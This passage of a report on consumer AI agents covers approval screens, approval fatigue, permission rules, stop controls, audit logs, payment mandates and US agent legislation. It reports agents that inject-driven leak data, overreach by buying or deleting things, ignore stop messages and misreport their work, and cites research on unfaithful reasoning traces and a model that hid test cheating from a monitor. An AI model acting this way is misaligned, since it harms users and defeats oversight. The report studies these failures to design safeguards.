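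Operator had an approval step, but the model decided when to use it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, describes a stricter design for purchases. The wallet is available first to American subscribers of ChatGPT Pro through dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, describes the steps:

1. The user adds a card once.
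2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint.
4. The payment network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, which the agent uses to pay.

The order of these steps is an improvement on Operator. An agent that doesn't ask has no token, so it can't pay. But the wallet can't protect a card the user has saved with a store, and Fowler's card was saved with his grocery service.

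An approval step can prevent an unrequested purchase and gives the user a chance to notice one that an attacker induced. The user can also catch a poor choice if the screen shows what is wrong with it. For example, a user who sees only a hotel's name and price can't tell that it is 40 minutes from the beach. Approval protects third parties least, because they depend on the user to refuse on their behalf.

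Approving actions one at a time can also fail when the harm comes from a combination of them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

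Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's limits.

| What the approval screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
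| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging that information around the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. Few users would spend half a minute on every request if their agent asked dozens of times a day.

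### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

In a test with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check stayed equally strict throughout.

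The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. But the decline during a session is hard to explain by the artificial setting, which was the same at the start.

In August, the automated check, a second model that reviews each action, replaced most manual approvals in Claude Code. In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded with the check on. But on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any permission checks, so the test shows little about what the check adds.

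Some users who are constantly prompted for approval turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files. Automatic approval was involved in 80 of them, and prompts that didn't explain what the command would do were involved in 31. Some reports involved both. Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they don't show how risky automatic approval is.

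One remedy is for the agent to ask for approval less often, and about bigger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single actions. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also describes products that let the user edit an action before approving it, so someone could accept a proposed trip but change the date.

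### An experiment with permission settings

Another remedy is to let users set rules in advance. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested whether ordinary people could protect themselves better by writing their own rules.

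The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same day of 18 actions, such as sorting emails and arranging a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond the assigned tasks. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

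Yan compared three designs:

- *Approval of each action:* the participant allowed or denied all 18.
- *Automated review:* a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant.
- *User-written rules:* before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

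| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review did, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three designs. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over such a short day.

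The main reason is that most rules only required the agent to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, a person had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically.

Choosing "ask" was sensible for spending, because choosing "never" would have blocked the airport ride the participant needed. "Ask" was less useful for private information, where every action that day was overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose it. They couldn't have known what the assistant would try to do.

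People who had written the rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on each action separately. This gap is harder to explain. Part of it is a selection effect, since the wariest participants chose "never" and so received no prompts for those actions. But the approval rate is still about 58% if every automatic block is counted as a refusal. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, although Yan's data can't show this. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs.

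The automated review performed better than its name in the table suggests. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. If the software had instead blocked every action the model referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the user needed.

The study simulated only one day, with no real money or messages at stake, and used only four broad categories. A rule such as "allow up to $40 for transport" might have worked better. The designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan also recruited some participants for the rules group later, without random assignment. In the original random sample, the rules did worse than approval of each action by an even wider margin, 25 points, but only 16 people in that sample had used them.

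### What does clicking "approve" prove?

A provider could point to those 133 approvals and argue that the users were responsible. Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, already makes users responsible for their agents' purchases, even if an agent chose a different product or merchant from the one the user intended. Link may refund a charge that went through without the user's biometric approval, up to $500, if the user asks within 120 days.

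There is a good argument for holding users to a clear approval, because someone who reads "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" and clicks "Allow" has extended the agent's authority to cover that purchase. Some of Yan's participants may have wanted the pass, in which case the "overreach" was a helpful suggestion and blocking it would not have protected them.

But people also approved overreach they had earlier rejected. In the group with rules, 56 prompts concerned actions the participant had said the assistant should *never* take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered, or they may have clicked without much thought. A record of the click doesn't show which, even if a fingerprint confirms who clicked.

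All three of Yan's designs used identical descriptions, yet approval rates differed a great deal. If the surrounding interface can influence users' answers that much, the company that designed it should share responsibility for the result. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests when the screen left out the facts they needed, and it would be unfair to blame the volunteers for those approvals.

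An approval should therefore count strongly against a user who saw the full price, the important conditions and any departure from the original request. It should count for much less if the prompt hid the consequence or came after dozens of others that day. When the agent picks the wrong product, Link's rule directs the user to the agent's provider, regardless of what the prompt showed or how many came before it.

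### Should every purchase need approval?

Wagman thinks ChatGPT Wallet's approval requirement will not and should not last, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". OpenAI also sees the requirement as temporary. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes a company statement saying it expected users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Visa's Jack Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet to imagine approving purchases a thousand times, until the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?"

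The evidence on fatigue partly supports them. By the thousandth request, a user is probably approving out of habit, so the approval provides little protection but still makes the user look responsible. But companies that sell payments and agents would benefit from removing a step at which customers change their minds, so their enthusiasm for removing it is not independent evidence.

The case for keeping approval is that limits set in advance are so far a poor substitute. They handle price and category well, but not matters of judgement. Approval is the user's last chance to notice that the flights are for the wrong weekend. Yan's participants were mostly unwilling to commit to a firm rule, even for private information. The strongest evidence of approval fatigue also comes from programmers, who may face hundreds of prompts a day. Most people make far fewer purchases, and may care more about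 a card charge than about an obscure command.

Providers could reasonably drop approval first for cheap, refundable purchases that the user has made before, such as the same groceries every Sunday. Anything expensive, unfamiliar or non-refundable should still need it. A provider that removes approval more widely should also accept more of the losses, since it can no longer argue that the customer checked the purchase.

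### Delay, cancellation and undo

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels, with a chance to undo the action afterwards. This avoids asking the user to approve every small step. A ten-minute hold would probably have saved Fowler's money, because his card app alerted him within a few minutes.

Delaying an agent's actions and letting the user undo them both work regardless of why the agent acted, so they cover unrequested actions, bad choices and injected commands. But the user has to notice the problem in time, so a clear notification is as important as the delay. A ten-minute delay doesn't help a user who is asleep or on a plane.

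Designers should also test whether an action can be reversed before they classify it as reversible, particularly when the reversal depends on another company's system. An agent can restore an email from the trash, but it can't take back a message that someone has read. Andrew asked his agent to restore the stranger to the waiting list, and it couldn't. Where no reversal exists, the agent should ask the user before acting.

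### A stop control that works

Yue sent her agent three messages telling it to stop, but if they reached it at all, they were just more text for the model to interpret. A stop control should instead act on the software around the model, by ending the process and withdrawing the agent's access to accounts and cards. It should work from any of the user's devices, because the agent may be running on a computer in another room.

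Some products offer partial stop controls. In Claude Code, a user can block a tool mid-session, and the block applies from the model's next tool call. Link lets users disconnect an agent from their wallet, and may refund a charge made after they do so. Neither can recall an email the agent has already sent, so a good stop control should also list what the agent finished and what it left half done. A half-finished task can cause problems, for example if the agent has cancelled an old flight but not booked the new one.

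Stopping the agent limits the damage from any of the four kinds of failure but doesn't undo what has already happened. It also requires someone to be there, and Heyneman was asleep while his agent negotiated. Claude Code's automated review partly compensates for the user's absence by returning to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A similar safeguard would have helped Heyneman only if a rule had blocked his agent's offers.

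## How can an agent's actions be traced and explained afterwards?

A good stop control lists what the agent finished before the user stopped it. After a serious mistake, people need a fuller record of what the user asked for, what the agent did, who approved it and which company's system allowed it. Usually no single company has all of this information.

### Three accurate records

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Aashis Luitel (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 but not to buy one. The agent orders a shirt anyway, and the user disputes the charge. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment firm has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

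The retailer can therefore raise doubts that the user can't easily answer. The user may have given the agent several tasks that week, including one that did allow a purchase, and the retailer can't tell which task led to the order. The provider can produce the user's request, but that alone doesn't prove the agent was working on it when it reached the checkout.

Users probably often tell an agent to find a product but not buy it. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment. Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, concedes that a dispute over a shirt is easy to dismiss. But the records could fail in the same way after an agent moves $40,000 or requests a prescription refill.

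### What an access token proves

Many websites let other software use a customer's account through OAuth, a standard that spares the customer from handing over a password. It works roughly like this:

1. The user logs in to the store and agrees that the agent may use the account.
2. The store issues an *access token*, a piece of data that stands for this permission.
3. The agent's software presents the token with each request.
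4. The store checks that the token is valid and covers this type of request, then carries it out.

The user may have completed the first step weeks ago, when they wanted the agent to be able to buy things. If they tell the agent today not to buy anything, the token is still valid and still permits checkout. The store can't see the new instruction, which stays inside the provider's system, so it accepts the token and fills the order.

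Many tokens don't prove who is using them. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that anyone who obtains a *bearer token* can use it, much as anyone can spend a banknote they find. Newer standards can tie a token to a key that only the right software holds. Others can make the permission more specific, or narrow it as it passes from one agent to the next. These standards would help with the shirt only if the provider turned "do not buy it" into a permission that excluded buying.

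An agent that logs in with the user's password leaves even less evidence. NIST warns that a business may then be unable to tell the agent from the person. Fowler had logged Operator in to his grocery account, so an ordinary record of its activity would not have shown whether he or the agent clicked the button.

### Luitel's five conditions

Luitel sets out five conditions for tracing an action across companies:

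1. *A binding of user, agent and task.* The provider signs a record of which account approved the task and which agent received the authority.
2. *Limits specific to the task.* The provider keeps the user's original words and turns them into rules that other companies' software can apply.
3. *Linkage across companies.* A reference number for the task travels with every request and appears in each company's records.
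4. *A check before each action.* The retailer compares a proposed purchase with the rules before accepting it.
5. *Tamper-evident records.* Nobody can change an entry later without leaving a sign of the change.

For the shirt, the rules might let the agent search for 15 minutes but forbid it to buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve this version before the agent started. When the agent tried to check out, the retailer would find the ban on buying and refuse, even though the agent's access token was valid. The user would then get a short receipt showing that the agent had searched three stores and tried to buy the shirt, but the purchase had not gone through.

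Only the fourth condition would stop the purchase, and only if the retailer asks for the signed record. Retailers have some reason to ask, since a refused order can't become a chargeback, but they also lose a sale each time they refuse one.

The third condition comes partly from Luitel's doctoral research, which followed organisations through years of data-breach records. When an organisation's identifier changed or didn't match between records, those records could not be linked into a single history. The records of an agent's purchase can become separated in the same way if the payment firm and the retailer label the same customer differently. The task reference fixes this without giving the agent any authority of its own.

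The first two conditions rely heavily on the provider, which translates the user's words and signs the record. A signature proves who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the provider could have misunderstood the request before signing. Luitel therefore wants the provider to keep the user's original wording, so that an investigator can compare it with the translation.

### What belongs in an action log?

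The provider's part of this evidence is an *action log*, a time-ordered record of the agent's instructions, tool calls, approvals and results. The software around the model should write this log, because a model asked to keep its own could leave things out.

A list of an agent's actions is rarely enough to explain them. A log of only the commands that deleted Summer Yue's emails, for example, would show what she already knew from her inbox. To investigate the deletion, someone would also need to know when compaction happened, which instructions remained in the model's input afterwards, and which messages reached the model after she told it to stop.

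A provider can make a log tamper-evident by calculating a *hash* for each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. The calculation for entry 13 includes the hash of entry 12, so if someone later changes entry 12, the stored hashes no longer match. The provider could still recalculate every hash from that point on, so another company should hold a copy of the latest one. Hashes only reveal changes made after the software wrote the log, not entries that were false from the start or actions the software never recorded.

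### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to create evidence of this kind for purchases. It relies on *mandates*, digitally signed records that other parties can check to see what the user allowed the agent to do. Davis Wright Tremaine described an early version in which an Intent Mandate recorded the user's instructions and a Cart Mandate confirmed a particular purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* instead uses a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for how it may pay.

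When the user is present, a purchase goes through these steps:

1. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout containing the details of the order.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved.
3. The user reviews the purchase there and signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the *credential provider*, the company that supplies the user's payment details. That company checks the mandate and releases a credential for the payment.
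5. The agent gives the merchant this credential and the Checkout Mandate. The merchant confirms that the order is the one it offered, and its payment processor takes the money.
6. The merchant and the processor return receipts that record whether they accepted or rejected the mandates.

If the user won't be present for the purchase, they sign *open* mandates in advance. These set limits on the purchase and include the agent's public key, which lets others recognise the agent's signature. When the agent finds something within the limits, it signs *closed* mandates for that specific order and presents both sets. The merchant and the payment companies then check the order against the user's limits.

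| Record | Who signs it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The merchant | What the merchant offered |
| Closed mandates, user present | The user, or a trusted provider for the user | Approval of this order and this payment |
| Open mandates, user absent | The user, or a trusted provider for the user | The limits in force, and which agent could act within them |
| Closed mandates, user absent | The agent, with its own key | Which order the agent chose under those limits |
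| Payment Receipt | The payment processor | Whether the processor accepted the payment |

Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, so the agent can't get approval for one order and use it for another. AP2 is designed to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), whose documentation also requires the signature on the Checkout Mandate to cover the merchant's signature, so the merchant can't later claim to have offered a different price.

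AP2 requires ordinary code for all these checks, even where a company uses a language model for other parts of the sale, so a persuasive message from the shopping agent can't get a $40 shirt approved under a $30 limit. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, which is a sensible assumption after the cases of Fowler and Yue.

### What no mandate can prove

If the agent in Luitel's example had shopped at a store that used AP2, the purchase would have failed because there was no mandate. But an agent that orders through the store's ordinary website with a saved card doesn't use the protocol. The missing mandate would then be weak evidence for the user, because the store had not asked for one.

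A mandate also does not prove that the agent understood its user. The agent drafts the mandates after deciding what the user wants, and the AP2 specification does not cover that decision. In Wagman's family holiday example, the agent could have written the wrong weekend into the limits. If the user had signed without noticing, every later check would have succeeded, and the airline would have had strong evidence that the user authorised those flights. The family would need their original request to prove the agent's mistake, and a mandate that did not include it could leave them worse off than having no mandate.

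A merchant can verify a signature made with the user's own credential, or it can rely on a list of providers it trusts to vouch for their users. The second option is easier for customers, but in a dispute, the evidence of the user's consent would come from the company whose agent may have acted without it.

One of AP2's safeguards depends on the agent's good behaviour, even though the agent is a potential attacker. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a rejection, so that it can't approve several orders from one permission. Two merchants that don't share records might each see a valid first use, so the credential provider should also check for repeats.

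The AP2 specification doesn't cover how companies resolve disputes, how long they keep mandates, how anyone retrieves them or how one agent transfers a mandate to another. These are serious gaps in a system meant to provide evidence, because users can't use records they can't obtain. AP2's designers acknowledge that automatic retrieval would be very useful.

EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, may fill some of these gaps with a draft framework for card payments by agents, on which it has asked for feedback. PYMNTS reports that the framework's proposed "Intent Services" would let the companies involved in a payment register what a consumer authorised and retrieve it before, during and after the transaction. That would come close to meeting Luitel's third condition, but only for card payments.

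### Which agent was it?

Tracing also requires a way to identify the agent. Davis Wright Tremaine describes three early schemes. Visa extends its existing identity standards with credentials that banks can check when they authorise a payment. Mastercard's tokens link a particular agent to a consumer's account and its mandates. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, lets known agent platforms attach a cryptographic proof to their visits. EMVCo is also considering a "know your agent" service and a marker for payments that involve an agent.

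These schemes mainly help merchants distinguish a known agent from an unknown bot. They would have addressed one of Amazon's complaints about Perplexity, which had declined to label its Assistant. They would help less in the shirt case, because a clearly identified agent from a reputable provider can still ignore its instructions.

Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards such as passkeys. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he lists three requirements: a verifiable identity for the agent, a defined scope of authorisation, and the ability to trace every action to a person who can withdraw permission. His organisation would help write such standards, so he has an interest in promoting them, but the list is sound. NIST describes FIDO's work on binding an agent's credentials to a user's identity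 as still at an early stage.

Identifying a person at the end of the chain is also different from holding that person responsible. If every trace ends at the user because the user's account is easiest to verify, better identification could strengthen the moral crumple zone that Elish described. The record should identify the provider and the version of its agent as clearly as it identifies the user.

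### The AI AGENT Act

Some of this could become a legal duty in the United States. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls it one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate consumer agents that can transact. The bill is mainly meant to promote competition. It would require large platforms to let users delegate their access to an agent of their choice, which would greatly change the legal position of Amazon's attempts to block agents.

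The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) contains several rules on records and delegation:

- An agent must keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request.
- It must not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
- It may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission.
- NIST must identify or develop standards for limited and revocable delegation, for verifying an agent's identity, and for auditable records.

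Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. No contract could waive these duties.

The draft counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers. If that definition became law, somebody like Andrew, who runs OpenClaw on his own computer, might have to register before his agent used a large platform's interface. He would also have to take reasonable measures to make the agent keep records. The definition would close a gap, since self-installed agents often have no obvious provider, but few hobbyists are likely to know that they count as providers.

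The bill doesn't settle the disputes in which the records would be used. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it doesn't establish when an agent can bind its user or how to allocate the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority. Luitel points out that it also wouldn't expressly require evidence to connect across companies. Each company in the shirt example could comply and still hold a record that doesn't match the others.

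The bill is also of little help when an agent controls the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user, as Operator and Comet did, because it is written for agents that enter through a separate interface. It covers only platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month, which excludes the gym. The duty to hand over records mentions only the user, so the stranger on the waiting list couldn't use it to find out what happened.

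### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST had begun working on related technical questions before the bill. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action and how to connect its identity to a human's. It also asked how to make logs tamper-proof and ensure *non-repudiation*, meaning that nobody can credibly deny an action or its approval afterwards.

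The paper lists questions and candidate standards, and doesn't explain how to build such a system. Its planned first project covers agents inside organisations, such as one that manages staff calendars. An employer can give its agent an identity, control the systems it uses and keep all the logs. The project excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Booth and colleagues say that later work could cover public-facing or individual agents, which would include the one in the shirt case.

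NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November conference session (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). It has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online hub for the project. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI". NIST plans to release material and review feedback continuously instead of setting another deadline.

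### A record is different from an explanation

Even a complete log doesn't tell the user why the agent bought the shirt. The obvious way to find out is to ask the agent, but its answer is a different kind of evidence. Three things are easy to confuse:

- the log, which the surrounding software writes as events happen;
- the *reasoning trace*, text that the model writes while working out what to do;
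- the explanation that the model gives when somebody asks about it later.

The log can be incomplete, but it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The other two come from the same model that made the mistake. Operator gave Fowler the wrong total for the eggs, and the AuthorizationBench agent that published sensitive code on a forum reported only its fix. Both reports were about simple facts, which are much easier to get right than motives.

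Companies that use agents seem to want reasoning traces as well as logs. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten governance practitioners and experts and on a survey of 370 executives. In the survey, 76.1% rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. Interviewees called reasoning traces a "gold-mine" for finding faults, because the traces show the steps by which the agent reached a decision. The study measures demand for traces and doesn't test whether the steps in a trace are the ones that determined the decision. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

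### Do models give their real reasons?

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it matches what caused the model's behaviour. Several experiments in 2025 showed that explanations can be unfaithful without looking suspicious.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to a system, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 19%. An agent's reasoning trace might therefore not show that it relied on something it should not have used.

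A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong even for simple arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is a valid way to add but not the one it had used.

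Reasoning traces can still be useful. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding model that sometimes cheated on its tests. A second model caught 95% of the main kinds of cheating when it could read the coding model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. Long tasks may force a model to write down more of what it is doing than a multiple-choice question does. But when the researchers trained the coding model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning the plan. A provider that trains its agent to produce reassuring traces could therefore make the traces worthless as evidence.

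These experiments used models from 2025, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to current agents. The results do suggest that a trace in which the agent wrote "the user said not to buy, but I'll order it anyway" is strong evidence against the provider, while a trace with no such sentence is only weak evidence in its favour.

A more reliable way to find a cause is to change one thing and run the task again. In Dignum and Dignum's conference trip example, the agent may have chosen an early flight home because it was on sale. Suppose an investigator runs the saved task 20 times with the sale price and 20 times without it, since an agent can act differently on the same input. If the agent picks the early flight 15 times with the sale and once without, the price was probably decisive, even if the agent gives a different reason. Only a provider that has kept copies of the web pages and the same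 version of the model can run this test properly.

The provider owes the explanation, so it should base it on the log and tests like these, and treat the model's own account as a hypothesis to check. Telling a user who has lost money that the agent says it misunderstood is not an adequate explanation.

### What should users be told?

Most users need a short summary rather than a log with hundreds of screenshots. It should cover what the agent did, what it cost, where it departed from the request, and what the user can still reverse. Software should take these facts from the log and from the companies involved. Operator's summary, for example, would have been correct if it had used the amount charged to the card. The summary should also identify the person or department that handles complaints.

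Users who dispute an agent's action need more, including the original instruction, the limits they approved and any mandate. They should be able to get these in a form their bank can check, without first having to persuade the provider's support staff.

### What should affected people be told?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. Nannini and colleagues list Article 50 among the rules that apply to agents for customer service, coding, sales and research.

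The rule is easy to apply to an agent that phones a restaurant to book a table, but harder to apply to one that sends an email from the user's own address, because the recipient has good reason to think the user wrote it. The best reading is that the duty still applies and that a line at the end of the message would satisfy it. An agent that fills in a web form may not interact with a person at all. As of early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

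Even a clear notice does little to help the restaurant if the agent books 12 tables by mistake. Article 50 doesn't require the agent to disclose whom it acts for, what it may agree to, or how to reach somebody who can correct an error. A merchant or a person negotiating with an agent needs all three. Heyneman's agent agreed to a sponsorship he couldn't afford, and the other side would have benefited far more from knowing the agent's spending limit than from knowing it was software.

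The stranger at the gym never interacted with Andrew's agent, so the duty wouldn't have covered him. He needed to know that another customer's account had cancelled his place, and how to get it back. The gym could have told him this from its own booking records. It could also have kept Andrew's name and messages private unless a formal complaint required them.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems give people stronger rights to an explanation of some decisions. For example, a rejected job applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them.

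### What should auditors be able to see?

Auditors have to find problems that no user has reported, so they need access to the logs of many tasks. These logs should include the model version, the permissions in force and how the agent logged in. Auditors should also be able to check a sample of the logs against the records of merchants and payment firms, because they could otherwise miss actions that the provider's log left out.

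The practitioners in Elsayed and Jones's study wanted an inventory of agents first, because companies can have thousands of agents with no clear owner. One healthcare specialist described how a colleague with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with people who lack that access, who could then see the records through the agent. If the log showed only the colleague's name, auditors couldn't tell who had made the request, so they need to see both whose permissions an agent used and who gave it the task.

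The AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk systems and enough information for deployers to interpret their output. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. No equivalent rule covers ordinary shopping agents, so an auditor's access depends largely on the provider's consent.

The volume of records is another obstacle. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Auditors cannot read that much unaided, so they will need search software and probably other AI models. They should then check a sample of the original entries themselves, because a model's summary of a log can contain mistakes.

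### Do fuller logs threaten privacy?

The best objection to this record-keeping is that an agent's log could be one of the most revealing files about a person. An agent that manages someone's inbox sees their medical appointments, debts and arguments. A log with full screenshots copies all of this to a second place, where hackers could steal it or a provider could use it for advertising. It also includes messages from friends and colleagues who never agreed to be logged. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* finds that the AI AGENT Act depends on privacy and security protections that are not yet in place.

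Shared records add a different risk, because a task reference that appears in every company's files makes it easier to follow a person from store to store, even if the reference is a random number. Luitel therefore wants the reference to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in that task.

AP2 limits what each company learns. The agent must disclose only the parts of an open mandate needed to check the order. This protects the customer's privacy and also keeps a store from learning, for example, that the customer would pay up to $150, which might tempt it to charge $149. The payment companies can use an order's hash to confirm which order they are paying for, without receiving a list of the items. A hash alone could still reveal the order, because somebody could calculate the hashes of many likely orders and look for a match. AP2 prevents this by requiring the merchant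 to use a type of signature that includes a random element, which makes the result impractical to guess.

The provider can also keep less data. To settle the shirt dispute, an investigator needs the instruction, the approved limits, the attempted purchase and the retailer's response, but not every page the agent looked at or the rest of the user's inbox. Reasoning traces should be kept for less time than tool calls and approvals, because they may contain guesses about the user and are less reliable as evidence. The provider could delete most of the detail once the period for complaints has passed.

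That would lose some evidence. A failure like Yue's can depend on details that seemed irrelevant at the time, and a provider that has deleted the agent's inputs can't rerun the task. This loss is probably acceptable for an agent that orders groceries, but if an agent moves large sums or permanently deletes files, the provider should keep more data, encrypt it, and record who opens it.

The hardest conflict is over who may delete the record. The AI AGENT Act's June draft lets users direct their agent to delete records, which the agent then no longer has to produce. This is a good rule for a user who wants no trace of a search for a divorce lawyer. But the log may be the only detailed evidence of harm to another person, and Andrew could have used the same power to erase the entry showing that his agent removed a stranger from the waiting list. A reasonable compromise would let users delete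 what they like until somebody complains, then require the provider to preserve the relevant entries. This would help the stranger only if they discovered the removal and complained before Andrew deleted the entry.

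## How can one test whether a design meets the three principles?

A log helps in a dispute only if someone outside the provider can use it to work out who allowed the action. A provider can check this before launch by staging a dispute, giving the records to an outsider and timing how long they take to identify who allowed it. Responsibility and transparency need similar tests, so someone has to turn each principle into requirements that a design can fail.

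### Requirements for a booking agent

Suppose a travel company offers an agent that books trips. A user asks it for a return flight and a hotel for a conference, with a total budget of $900, refundable fares only, and at least two hours between connecting flights. The agent may book within those limits without asking, but must ask about anything else. The pass marks below are illustrative and don't come from any law or standard.

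| Principle | Requirement | Test | Measure | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Every action has a named party in charge | Pick 50 actions from the log and contact the party named for each | Parties who accept the action as theirs and can stop the agent | All 50, within 15 minutes each |
| Responsibility | The agent makes no booking outside the limits | Run 3,000 varied trips on imitation travel sites | Bookings outside the limits | None |
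| Accountability | An outsider can establish who allowed a booking | Stage 20 disputes and give an investigator only the records | Correct answers within an hour | 19 of 20, with nobody wrongly blamed |
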